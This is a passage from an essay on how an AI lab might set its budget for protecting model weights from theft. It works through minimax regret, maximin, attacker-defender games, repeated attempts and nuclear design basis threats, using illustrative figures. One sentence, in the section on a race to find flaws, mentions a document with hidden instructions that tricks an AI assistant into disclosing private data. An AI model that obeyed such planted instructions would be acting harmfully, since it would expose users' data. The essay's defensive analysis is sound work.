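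TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend Savage's rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. A lab's board is in a similar position, because after a theft it will have to explain why it didn't buy more protection. The slides also note that RAND's policy analysts use the rule a lot, and analysts can apply it across a large number of scenarios. However, the rule ignores how likely an attack is. In the table, Restricted beats Hardened because of what would happen if a state service attacked, and it would still do so if the chance of that were one in a million.

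The minimax regret choice also changes when the lab treats theft itself as an outcome, but in the opposite direction from the maximin choice. If any attack that gets past one package would also get past every cheaper one, the largest regret for Restricted is 6,400, in a year when thieves beat it but would have failed against Isolated (10,400 minus 4,000). The largest regret for Isolated is its price of 4,000, which is wasted if no theft would have happened without it or if thieves succeed despite it. Baseline and Hardened do worse, at 9,900 and 9,700. A lab that follows minimax regret therefore moves from Restricted to Isolated, while one that follows maximin moves from Isolated to Baseline. Both changes come from ignoring the success probabilities, which are among the lab's better estimates.

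The size of the loss matters just as much. If the lab uses the loss of 100,000, which includes harm to everyone else, and again averages over success and failure, the largest regret is 46,400 for Restricted and still 4,000 for Isolated.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

The usual objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the lab doesn't want can change which of the other options it buys. Suppose someone proposes a fifth package, Shelved, which keeps the new model's weights in an offline vault for the year. Nobody can steal them, but the lab gives up 4,300 in revenue whatever happens. Shelved has the lowest total against a top-priority operation, so adding it raises every other package's regret in that column by 2,700.

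| Package | No attack | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 5,400 | 6,600 | 5,700 | 6,600 |
| Hardened | 100 | 500 | 3,700 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Restricted | 400 | 0 | 0 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 3,400 | 2,100 | 2,700 | **4,000** |
| Shelved | 4,300 | 3,700 | 1,900 | 0 | 4,300 |

Considering the Shelved proposal leads the lab to switch from Restricted to Isolated, even though it rejects Shelved and nothing about Restricted, Isolated or the attackers has changed. The switch raises its security budget tenfold.

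This breaks a condition that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that adding a package never changes how the others rank against each other. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and equal weighting all satisfy it. John Milnor, who helped start the practice of judging decision rules by such conditions, or axioms, compared several rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951) for cases where the decision-maker faces an indifferent world instead of an opponent.

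Regret measures avoidable damage, and with Shelved on the list, the lab could have avoided more of the damage from a top-priority operation. A defender of regret could therefore argue that Shelved is relevant. But this dependence on the list makes the rule easy to manipulate. A head of security who wants Isolated could get it by adding Shelved, without persuading anyone that an attack is likely. A lab that uses minimax regret should settle the list of packages before anyone calculates, then check whether dropping any losing package changes the winner.

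### Rules for sets of probabilities

Labs are rarely as ignorant as these four rules assume. The lab's advisers can't agree on a single probability, but between them they can defend a range. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) provides the theory behind a rule for such cases. The decision-maker keeps every set of probabilities that seems possible, works out the expected result of each option under each set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. A lab that is counting costs would choose the package whose highest expected total cost is lowest.

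Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a drawn ball usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. Red and black can't both be less likely than 50%, so no single probability for the second urn can explain this preference, but a set of probabilities can. If the second urn might hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, the worst-case expected winnings from betting on either colour are $0, compared with $50 for the first urn.

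"Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" proves that people whose preferences satisfy five axioms choose as if they were ranking each option by its lowest expected utility across some set of probability distributions. Three of the axioms are standard. The fourth requires that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same sure result doesn't change the preference. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, allows people to value a hedge by requiring that a random mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either.

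The fifth axiom conflicts with one of Milnor's conditions, which requires the mixture to be exactly as good as the two options. According to *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of course notes, equal weighting is the only standard rule that satisfies this condition. The second urn suggests that the condition is too strict. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Neither colour alone guarantees that chance, so it is reasonable to prefer the coin toss.

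Suppose the lab accepts every probability between its two advisers' guesses: 7% to 15% for criminals, 2% to 10% for a state service and 1% to 5% for a top-priority operation. Every package costs at least as much in a year with an attack as in a quiet year, so its expected cost is highest at the top of all three ranges. The lab therefore buys Restricted, the best package under the higher guesses. In a table like this one, the rule means planning for the highest defensible probabilities.

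A wider range makes the lab more cautious. If the lab accepts only the lower guesses, it minimizes ordinary expected cost and buys Hardened. If the upper limits are twice the lower guesses, Restricted is slightly better, at 668 against 670. If the lab accepts every possible probability, including a 100% chance of a top-priority operation, the rule becomes maximin and the lab buys Isolated.

Some comparisons don't depend on the lab's caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which builds on this theory, calls a choice objectively rational if it does at least as well under every set of probabilities. Rejecting Baseline and Isolated meets that standard, because Hardened beats Baseline and Restricted beats Isolated throughout the advisers' ranges. The lab's attitude to uncertainty matters only when it chooses between Hardened and Restricted.

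If the lab finds planning entirely for the top of the range too pessimistic, it could instead use the weighted average of best and worst expected outcomes that Farber discusses. Restricted then beats Hardened if the lab gives the pessimistic end a weight of at least 34%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version, which combines the worst case with a best estimate, weighted by the decision-maker's confidence in that estimate. If the lab's best estimate is the lower set of guesses, it should buy Hardened only if its confidence is above about 66%.

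The proof doesn't establish which probabilities a lab should accept, and under the unweighted rule one person can determine the lab's choice. In the earlier choice between Hardened and Restricted, with a state service as the only attacker, the break-even probability was 7.5%. One expert whose range goes above that figure would commit the lab to Restricted, even if 20 others stayed below it. Savage called a similar method of combining a group's opinions "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same however many people hold it. He added that members might lie about their beliefs to influence the result. The lab can reduce both problems by requiring evidence for any figure that extends the range.

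### Regret when the strength of the defences is uncertain

Researchers have also used regret when it is unclear how well defences work. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation Against Attackers With Uncertain Intentions* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies it to attackers whose aims are unknown. *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) applies it to security controls such as firewalls and staff training, and tests the results by simulation.

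Zhang and Malacaria represent an organisation as an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take from the outside to a target such as a database. Each control multiplies the attacker's chance of completing certain steps by some value, so a control with a value of 0.4 reduces a 100% chance to 40%. The attacker takes the route most likely to succeed, and the organisation's risk is the chance of success on that route. They measure regret as the risk under the chosen controls divided by the lowest risk the organisation could have achieved had it known how well each control worked.

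In one example, an attacker has two routes, and the defender must protect both. One pair of controls would leave an estimated 30% risk on each route, and another pair would leave 40%, but every estimate could be wrong by up to half in either direction. Regret here is the risk left by the chosen pair divided by the risk the other pair would have left. In the worst case for the first pair, it leaves a 45% risk when the second would have left 20%, a regret of 2.25. In the worst case for the second pair, it leaves 60% when the first would have left 15%, a regret of 4. The defender therefore buys the first pair, which has the lower maximum regret.

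The main experiments used 20 random graphs of each of four sizes, with a budget equal to 70% of the cost of buying every control. Each control's value could again be wrong by up to 50%. Controls were chosen using 500 random scenarios, and the choices were tested on 1,000 new ones. The benchmark was a plan that treats the middle of each range as correct. The experiments also included a new rule, min-product, which minimises the product of the risks across all scenarios.

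| Graph | Average risk with middle values | Reduction with minimax regret | Reduction with min-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes, 3 layers | 0.223 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 50 nodes, 5 layers | 0.071 | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| 100 nodes, 5 layers | 0.154 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 100 nodes, 10 layers | 0.022 | 9.8% | 11% |

Both rules beat the benchmark, and min-product did at least as well as minimax regret every time. But the rules were scored on average risk, which was likely to favour min-product because minimax regret is designed to limit the worst case. Zhang and Malacaria acknowledge that min-product offers no worst-case guarantee. Simple cases contradict their argument that a product is more sensitive to high risks than an average is. For example, risks of 0.1 and 0.4 have a smaller product than risks of 0.2 and 0.25, although both their average and their maximum are higher.

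The position of the controls made a much larger difference. A plan that bought the most effective controls regardless of their position left an average risk of 0.418 in the graphs with 50 nodes and five layers, about six times the benchmark. A lab could make the same mistake by buying excellent protection for routes that attackers can avoid.

Like the results of Fielder and colleagues, these results help a lab spend a fixed budget more than they help it set one, because the model assumes an attack will happen. The gains are also hard to confirm outside a simulation. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), a later study of how well language models choose defences, notes that nobody can observe exactly how effective a control is, so "optimal" means optimal within the model.

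Zhang and Malacaria also warn against using minimax regret to choose between mutually exclusive options. In their case study, a household picks one of three bundles of smart-home devices, and they consider it meaningless to divide one bundle's risk by another's when the household can't have both. This objection seems too strong, though it would also count against the lab's regret table, since the lab can buy only one of its four packages. A lab that bought Restricted and lost its weights could sensibly wish it had bought Isolated, because it had to choose between them. But the lab does have to measure regret as a difference rather than a ratio, because Baseline costs nothing if nobody attacks, and the other packages' totals can't be divided by zero.

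## Allowing for attackers who respond to defences

The methods so far treat the attempt probability as fixed but unknown. For a deliberate theft, it also depends partly on the defences the lab buys. Poor flood barriers don't make a flood more likely, but a thief who learns that a lab's defences are weak has more reason to try. An adaptive attacker observes the defences and changes target, method or effort in response.

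A lab that ignores how attackers respond to its defences can undermine its own estimate of the attack probability. Suppose the lab faces only a state service and puts the probability of an attempt at 2%. In the worked example (illustrative figures, in millions of dollars for one year), the expected total cost is 180 for Baseline, 220 for Hardened and 440 for Restricted, so the lab chooses Baseline and spends nothing. But an attempt against Baseline would succeed nine times in ten. If the service knows that, 2% is probably much too low, partly because the lab relied on that estimate when it chose Baseline.

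### The dispute over threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to decide how to protect thousands of possible targets. Several of the methods for setting priorities used one formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the attempt probability, vulnerability is the success probability and consequence is the loss, so risk here means expected loss.

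Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone tries to rob a lab this year. An attempt has an 80% chance of success during the half of the year when the lab is moving its servers, and a 20% chance in the other half. Multiplying the averages gives a 5% chance of theft, but if the attacker waits for the move, the chance is 8%. Cox also pointed out that these risks can't simply be added together, and that risk scores don't show how to divide a budget, because the largest risk may be very expensive to reduce.

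Better data could fix some of these faults. Cox's more basic objection was to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents, instead of modelling how they pursue their goals with the information they have. Cox recommended a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best result after that response.

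The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took a middle position. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk, but described risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product. It also told the department to recognise how complex each term is for terrorism and to build up its social science expertise. The council found the department's analysis strong for natural disasters but in need of substantial improvement elsewhere, according to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010). In a 2008 review of the department's bioterrorism assessment, the council had already recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences.

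Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities and considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorists, a natural hazard or a machine.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike machines, can read the analyst's report and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. Whichever attack the experts rank third then becomes the most likely, so any ranking they produce is wrong. If another attacker picks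 whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking is right, even a random one.

Keeping the report secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success or B with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. B looks better for the attacker, so a conventional analysis would recommend defending only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will turn to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

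Past attacks can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented attack records in which some attackers are much more skilled than others, but the defender doesn't know that.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

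A defender who sees only the last row will strengthen the defences against A. That pushes attackers towards B, where each group succeeds about twice as often. A lab could make the same mistake with its incident log. If the most skilled intruders have always come in through suppliers, the supplier route will look weaker than it is, and other routes will look safer than they are.

Ezell objected that such toy examples don't show what would happen in a full-scale analysis. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but a lab also needs to know how large the error usually is, which invented examples can't show. Brown and Cox's own calculation of lives saved also uses probabilities, including the 60% chance that B will work. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to use probabilities than about what to assign them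 to. Ezell and colleagues assign them to the attacker's actions, and Brown and Cox assign them to what the attacker might know.

### Deterrence in the worked example

Cox's two-level method models the problem as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The lab moves first by buying a package. The attacker sees the package and then decides whether to attack. To choose well, the lab works backwards from the attacker's decision.

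Suppose a state service values the weights at 5,000. An attempt costs it 50 against Baseline, 200 against Hardened, 1,500 against Restricted and 5,000 against Isolated. These figures are also illustrative. The service's expected gain is

success probability × 5,000 − cost of the attempt

Against Hardened, for example, the gain is 0.60 × 5,000 − 200 = 2,800. The service attacks if the gain is positive.

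| Package | Cost of an attempt | Service's expected gain | Does it attack? | Lab's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 4,450 | Yes | 9,000 |
| Hardened | 200 | 2,800 | Yes | 6,100 |
| Restricted | 1,500 | −500 | No | **400** |
| Isolated | 5,000 | −4,750 | No | 4,000 |

Restricted deters the service even though an attempt would still have a one-in-five chance of success, so the lab pays only the 400 for security. The lab would gain nothing here from the much stronger defences of Isolated. Restricted costs 300 more than Hardened but lowers the lab's total by 5,700.

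The game probably exaggerates how readily states attack weak targets. In it, the service is certain to attack a lab with Hardened. If ten labs had each faced one such attempt a year for three years, about 18 thefts would have succeeded, but none is publicly known. Some thefts may have stayed secret. Earlier models were also less valuable, and intelligence services have other uses for their staff. A "yes" in the table is therefore better read as a strong incentive to attack than as a forecast.

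Restricted's advantage also depends on a fairly narrow margin. Restricted stops deterring the service if an attempt costs less than 1,000, the success probability rises above 0.30, or the service values the weights at more than 7,500.

### Falling attack costs

If attacks become ten times cheaper, an attempt against Restricted costs the service 150 and has an expected gain of 850. The service attacks, and the lab's total rises from 400 to 2,400. Isolated still deters the service, because an attempt would cost 500 and have an expected return of only 250. But Isolated costs the lab 4,000, so a lab that counts only its own loss keeps Restricted and accepts the attack. Including harm to everyone else raises the loss to 100,000 and Restricted's total to 20,400, while Isolated's total stays at 4,000. Cheaper attacks can therefore widen the gap between what suits the lab and what suits the public.

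Some attack costs appear to be falling. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) writes that AI tools for attackers have become dramatically cheaper, and that open-source models and ready-made attack software make them available to every kind of attacker. Attackers used to need scarce skills to find flaws, write code to exploit them and move through a network, but they can now do more of this work by using more computing power. Bono assumes this and gives no figures, so a lab can't use the paper to tell how close attacks are to becoming ten times cheaper.

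Cheaper tools also barely reduce some of a state's costs, such as those of recruiting insiders, staying hidden for months and risking exposure. AI mainly replaces skilled technical work. If that work makes up two-thirds of the 1,500 needed to attack Restricted, making it ten times cheaper lowers the total to 600, and deterrence fails. If it makes up one-third, the total falls only to 1,050, and deterrence just holds. A lab could ask its red team what share of the work in an attack AI can do.

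AI can also raise an attack's chance of success. Bono models two effects: AI makes attacks more powerful, and it helps attackers get round the particular defences they face. Suppose that attacks succeed 20% of the time when neither side uses AI, and that defensive AI lowers this to about 6%. In Bono's formula, doubling the attacks' power raises the success rate to 11%. If attackers also halve the effectiveness of the defensive AI, the rate rises to 17%. The second effect grows with the defender's spending, because there is more defence to get round.

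Labs can use the same tools to attack themselves and fix what they find. Bono expects this to reduce the attackers' advantage without removing it, since a defender has to fix each flaw without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one way in. Bono considers it more important to share information about attacks, both within and between organisations. In the model, if warnings from each part of a system fully inform the defence of the others, adding parts gives the attacker no further advantage. But a lab that shares its warnings bears the burden of doing so while every lab benefits, so labs may share too little.

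### Attackers who can try again

The worked example allows one attempt a year. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, let the attacker choose how many to make. They add this choice to the Gordon-Loeb model, in which the attempt probability doesn't respond to spending. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and costs *c*, and success is worth *G*, the attacker chooses the number of attempts *y* that maximises

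*G* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*

The attacker gives up entirely once *s* is at or below 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), which is close to *c*/*G* when *c* is small relative to *G*. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence.

In one of their examples, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10, an attempt costs 1, and it succeeds 75% of the time if the defender spends nothing. Spending *z* lowers that to 0.75/(*z* + 1). The figures in the table come from their formulas, which allow fractions of an attempt.

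| Spending | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | **6.9** |

In the one-sided Gordon-Loeb model, with one certain attempt, the optimal spending is 1.74. But the attacker responds to that spending by increasing attempts from 1.9 to 3.6, and it removes only about a quarter of the risk. The defender does best by spending 6.88, nearly four times as much, which ends the attacks. That amount is about 74% of the expected loss without spending, twice the 37% cap. In general, Ebel and Mitra find that optimal spending can approach the entire potential loss.

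A small change in vulnerability can also change the right budget abruptly. In another of their examples, the loss and the attacker's gain are both $100,000, each attempt costs $10,000, and very vulnerable systems are expensive to improve. If an attempt initially succeeds 79% of the time, the best budget under their formulas is about $90,000, which is enough to deter the attacker. At 80%, deterrence costs slightly more than the expected loss, so the best budget is zero. The two choices cost the defender nearly the same at that point, so a slight error loses little money. The public would care much more, because spending the $90,000 prevents the breach and spending nothing makes it very likely.

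Repeated attempts matter a great deal in the lab's example. After the tenfold fall in attack costs, a service facing Restricted would plan up to nine attempts, because even the ninth adds more to its expected gain than the 150 it costs. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, so the lab's total is about 9,060 instead of 2,400. Isolated still deters the service and keeps the total at 4,000, so it becomes much the better choice, even when only private loss is counted.

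This calculation assumes, as Ebel and Mitra do, that the attempts are independent. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the lab, which can then close the route and watch for further attempts. If the service uses the same method each time, a defence that stopped it once will probably stop it again. Nine attempts are therefore unlikely to give the service an 87% chance of success, but the lab would be unwise to assume there will be only one. Detecting a failed attempt is useful even when it is too late to catch the intruder.

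### A race to find flaws

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a different problem, attacks on AI systems in use. An example is a document with hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into disclosing private data. The defender and the attacker race to find a flaw. If the attacker wins, the attack continues until the defender repairs the flaw. The attacker doesn't bother to search if

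discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain × search productivity ÷ search cost

The two rates are the defender's, and the gain is what the attacker earns per unit of time that the flaw stays open. If searching becomes half as expensive, the defender must double the product of the two rates to deter the attacker, by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster or both.

In the illustrative calculations, the defender's best policy changes as attacks get cheaper. When the attacker's search cost is 4 or more, the existing defences are enough. At 0.6, full deterrence is still worth paying for, and it costs 2.58 if the defender improves both the discovery and repair rates, or 3.40 if it can improve only discovery. At 0.125, deterrence is too expensive, so the defender puts all its extra money into repair, accepting more break-ins but keeping them short.

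A lab protecting its weights can't fall back on repair in this way. It can fix the vulnerability that a thief used, but the thief keeps the copy. The stolen weights lose their value only as better models appear, and security spending doesn't speed that up. Protecting weights therefore resembles the version with a fixed repair rate, where deterrence is more expensive and the defender can do less if it fails.

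Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testing eventually finds and fixes every flaw in a finite set if each remaining flaw always has some minimum chance of being found, repairs work, and later changes don't undo them. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each one per round of testing, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remains. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, the defender may eventually fix each flaw but always have others left to fix. Labs are probably in this situation, because they constantly change their models, chips and software.

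### When the attacker's goals are unknown

The games above require an estimate of what the weights are worth to the attacker, which the lab doesn't know either. But this value is easier to use than an attack probability, because the lab can apply one range of values to every package and get a different prediction for each. The service attacks if the weights are worth more to it than the cost of an attempt divided by the attempt's chance of success.

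| Package | Service attacks if it values the weights above | With attacks ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56 | 5.6 |
| Hardened | 333 | 33 |
| Restricted | 7,500 | 750 |
| Isolated | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose the lab knows only that the valuation is between 3,000 and 12,000. At the original attack costs, the service attacks Baseline and Hardened throughout that range, attacks Restricted only in the upper half, and never attacks Isolated. Restricted costs the lab 400 if the service doesn't attack it and 2,400 if it does, which is less than any other package either way. If the lab counts only its private loss, it can therefore choose Restricted without a more precise estimate of the valuation.

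The choice is harder with a loss of 100,000. Restricted costs 400 if the valuation is below 7,500 and 20,400 if it is above, while Isolated costs 4,000 either way. Isolated is the choice under maximin, and also under minimax regret, since its largest regret is 3,600 and Restricted's is 16,400.

*Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2012) uses ranges like this for a government that protects many targets. The government knows a lower and an upper limit for how much the attacker values each target, but has no probabilities within those limits. Assuming the worst about every target at once would be very cautious, so the paper uses a "budget of uncertainty", which limits how far the estimates can be wrong together. It also uses the "price of robustness", which is what the defender gives up to be protected against bad estimates.

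*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) compares maximin with minimax regret in games of this kind. In its example, a defender can protect one of three targets at a time and chooses which one at random, with set probabilities. A higher score is better for the defender.

| Target | Defender's score if protected | If unprotected | Maximin protects it | Minimax regret protects it |
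|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 100% of the time | 34% |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0% | 22% |

A defender using maximin concentrates on target 1 because it has the worst score, even though protecting it improves the result by only one point. That defender could end up 11 points worse off than with the best choice. Using minimax regret instead spreads the protection and limits the shortfall to 6.2 points. A lab could make the same mistake as the maximin defender by spending heavily on the most frightening route into its network when no affordable measure would do much to close it.

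Nguyen and colleagues also develop ways to choose which questions to ask experts, since reducing uncertainty about the attacker often doesn't improve the decision. In the lab's example with external harm included, the useful question is whether a state service would value the weights at more than 7,500. A more precise estimate between 8,000 and 12,000 wouldn't change the lab's decision.

Adversarial risk analysis goes further and puts probabilities on the attacker's goals and beliefs. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, describe how it works:

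1. The defender states how uncertain it is about the attacker's preferences and about the attacker's own estimates of success.
2. A computer draws one possible attacker from those distributions and finds that attacker's best action against a given set of defences.
3. It repeats this many times. The share of draws that end in an attack is the attempt probability for those defences.
4. The defender repeats the process for every option and chooses the one with the best expected result.

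If the lab treats every valuation from 3,000 to 12,000 as equally likely, the attempt probability is 100% for Baseline and Hardened, 50% for Restricted and zero for Isolated. The expected total cost of Restricted is 400 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,400, which is still the lowest if only private loss is counted. Including external harm raises it to 10,400, which makes Isolated the better choice. It would remain so as long as the chance of a valuation above 7,500 was at least 18%.

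Adversarial risk analysis meets Cox's objection because the attempt probability comes from a model of the attacker and changes with the defences. It also keeps the probabilities that Ezell and colleagues wanted. But the lab still has to guess the distribution. Raising the upper limit from 12,000 to 20,000 increases Restricted's attempt probability from 50% to 74%, and the lab can't tell from theft records which limit is right. Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate their framework with a 60-person document-management firm that might face an attack intended to take its service offline. Such an attacker's motives are probably easier to guess than those of a foreign intelligence service.

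### What attackers see and how they decide

All these games assume that attackers observe the defences. Ebel and Mitra's attacker knows the exact success probability, and Nguyen and colleagues' attacker knows how often the defender protects each target. Adversarial risk analysis allows attackers to misjudge their chances, but in the version above they still see which defences are in place.

A real service may know much less, and its ignorance can hurt the lab. Suppose the lab has bought Restricted, but the service thinks it still has Hardened. The service expects a gain of 2,800 and attacks, so the lab's total is 2,400 instead of 400. The lab would have saved up to 2,000 by convincing the service that the lab's defences had improved. This is a reason to let outside auditors test the defences and publish an overall verdict. Publishing details could make an attack cheaper. A lab with Hardened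 might be tempted to pretend to have Restricted, but the bluff would last only until someone probed its network.

The games also assume that attackers weigh gains against costs. Some may not, because of pride, internal politics or orders from someone who never sees the estimates. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) examines what happens when a defender is wrong about this. In its model, a government divides $675 million among 47 US urban areas and faces a terrorist who may or may not respond to the defences. Planning for a responsive attacker was usually better, even when the attacker had well over a 50% chance of being unresponsive.

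The same is true in the lab's example. Suppose an unresponsive service has a 2% chance of attacking regardless of what the lab buys, while a responsive one attacks whenever it expects a gain. Restricted has the lowest expected total cost if there is more than about a 4% chance that the service is responsive. The lab overspends by 260 if it buys Restricted and the service is unresponsive, but loses 8,600 more than it had to if it buys Baseline and the service is responsive.

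The 4% is so low partly because the example assumes a responsive service is certain to attack a weak lab. Shan and Zhuang's result doesn't rely on this assumption, because they give both kinds of terrorist the same overall chance of attacking. However, they leave out deterrence, so their terrorist can only move to another target. Their result therefore supports planning for attackers who look for weak points, but doesn't show that a defender can deter anyone from attacking.

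### States seeking strategic advantage

A criminal group wants to make money, so a defence that makes theft unprofitable has a good chance of stopping it. A state may want a military or economic lead over a rival, and such a lead has no market price. If its leaders believe that the best model could decide a future conflict, they might value the weights at far more than 7,500, the value at which Restricted stops deterring a state service.

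A state's valuation of stolen weights still has an upper limit, because it wouldn't pay more for them than for the cheapest other way to get the same advantage. It could train its own model, steal from a less protected lab or wait. If its own companies are six to 12 months behind, as Amodei says Chinese companies are, a theft gains it at most about a year, though it could steal again when the next model appears. But the state may value that year at much more than any figure in the lab's accounts.

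A state also has more than money to consider when it plans an attempt. An operation uses skilled people who could be working on another target, may reveal methods the state wanted to keep for later, and can lead to sanctions or retaliation if the victim traces it. The standard operations in RAND's fourth attacker class compete with one another for staff, so a lab that doubles the effort needed to steal from it can plausibly make itself a lower priority. The public benefits less than the lab does, because the state may then steal from someone else.

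Top-priority operations are much harder to deter. The lab estimates that they have an 80% chance of success against Restricted and 30% against Isolated. If they cost the state three times as much as a standard operation, they would be worthwhile against Restricted if the state values the weights above about 5,600, and against Isolated if it values them above 50,000. A state that has made the theft one of its handful of most important goals may well value the weights above 5,600, and possibly above 50,000. The probability of an attempt then depends much more on the state's politics than on the lab's defences. For that attacker, the lab must again judge whether this probability exceeds the break-even for moving from Restricted to Isolated, which is 72% counting only private loss and 7.2% with external harm included.

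## Building defences to stop a named class of attacker

A lab can set its security budget without estimating how likely an attack is. It names the attacker it wants to stop, decides the highest chance of success it will accept if that attacker tries, and buys the cheapest security package that meets that limit.

In the worked example, with illustrative prices in millions of dollars for one year, the rule leads to these choices:

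| Ceiling on success | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hardened (100) | Restricted (400) | Isolated (4,000) |
| 20% | Hardened (100) | Restricted (400) | None |
| 10% | Hardened (100) | Isolated (4,000) | None |
| 5% | Restricted (400) | Isolated (4,000) | None |

With a ceiling of 20%, the lab buys Hardened to stop a criminal group and Restricted to stop a state service. No package meets that ceiling against a top-priority operation, which has a 30% chance of success even against Isolated. With a ceiling of 10%, the lab needs Isolated to stop the state service, which raises its budget from 400 to 4,000.

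Restricted only just meets the 20% ceiling. If new tests raised the state service's chance of success from 20% to 21%, the lab would have to spend ten times as much. Partial protection also has no value under this rule. Isolated cuts a top-priority operation's chance of success from 80% to 30%, but that is still above the 20% ceiling.

The ceilings in the table apply to a single attempt. If a state service makes three independent attempts against Restricted, its chance of at least one success is about 49%. To keep the yearly chance to 20%, the lab would have to keep each attempt's chance of success to about 7%, and only Isolated does that. So the lab still has to assume how often the attacker will try, even though it no longer estimates whether the attacker will try at all.

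If no package of defences within a lab's spending ceiling would stop its chosen attacker, the lab can raise the ceiling, put off building the model or ask the government for help. US nuclear regulators dealt with a similar problem in the 1960s.

### Design basis threats in nuclear security

A design basis threat is a written description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the one for American nuclear power plants, and the plants' owners pay for the defences. The public version describes well-trained, armed attackers who may have inside help. The commission keeps their number and exact weapons secret. It requires "high assurance" of protection instead of setting a numerical limit on risk, and it tests each plant with a mock attack at least once every three years.

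After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission strengthened the hypothetical attacker that plants must be able to stop. In April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for the new version by October 2004. Congress then told it to put the change into its regulations, which it did in 2007. The revised attackers can strike in several groups at once, bring a bomb by water and use a cyberattack. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, has estimated that plants spent more than $2 billion extra on security in the years after 2001, or roughly $30 million for each of about 65 sites.

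The commission based this attacker partly on what guards could stop, describing the design basis threat as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. In 2006, GAO reported that the commission's staff had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. GAO found the process generally logical, but said such changes gave the appearance of being based on what the industry thought feasible rather than on what terrorists might do.

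The design basis threat excludes enemy states. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, ruled that plant owners didn't have to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The ruling came during a dispute over whether reactors planned for Turkey Point in Florida should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The commission reasoned that defending the country was the job of the armed forces and security agencies, that companies couldn't practically do it, and that the information they would need was secret. A federal court upheld the rule in 1968. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later used similar reasoning about hijacked airliners, leaving active defence against them to the military and aviation security.

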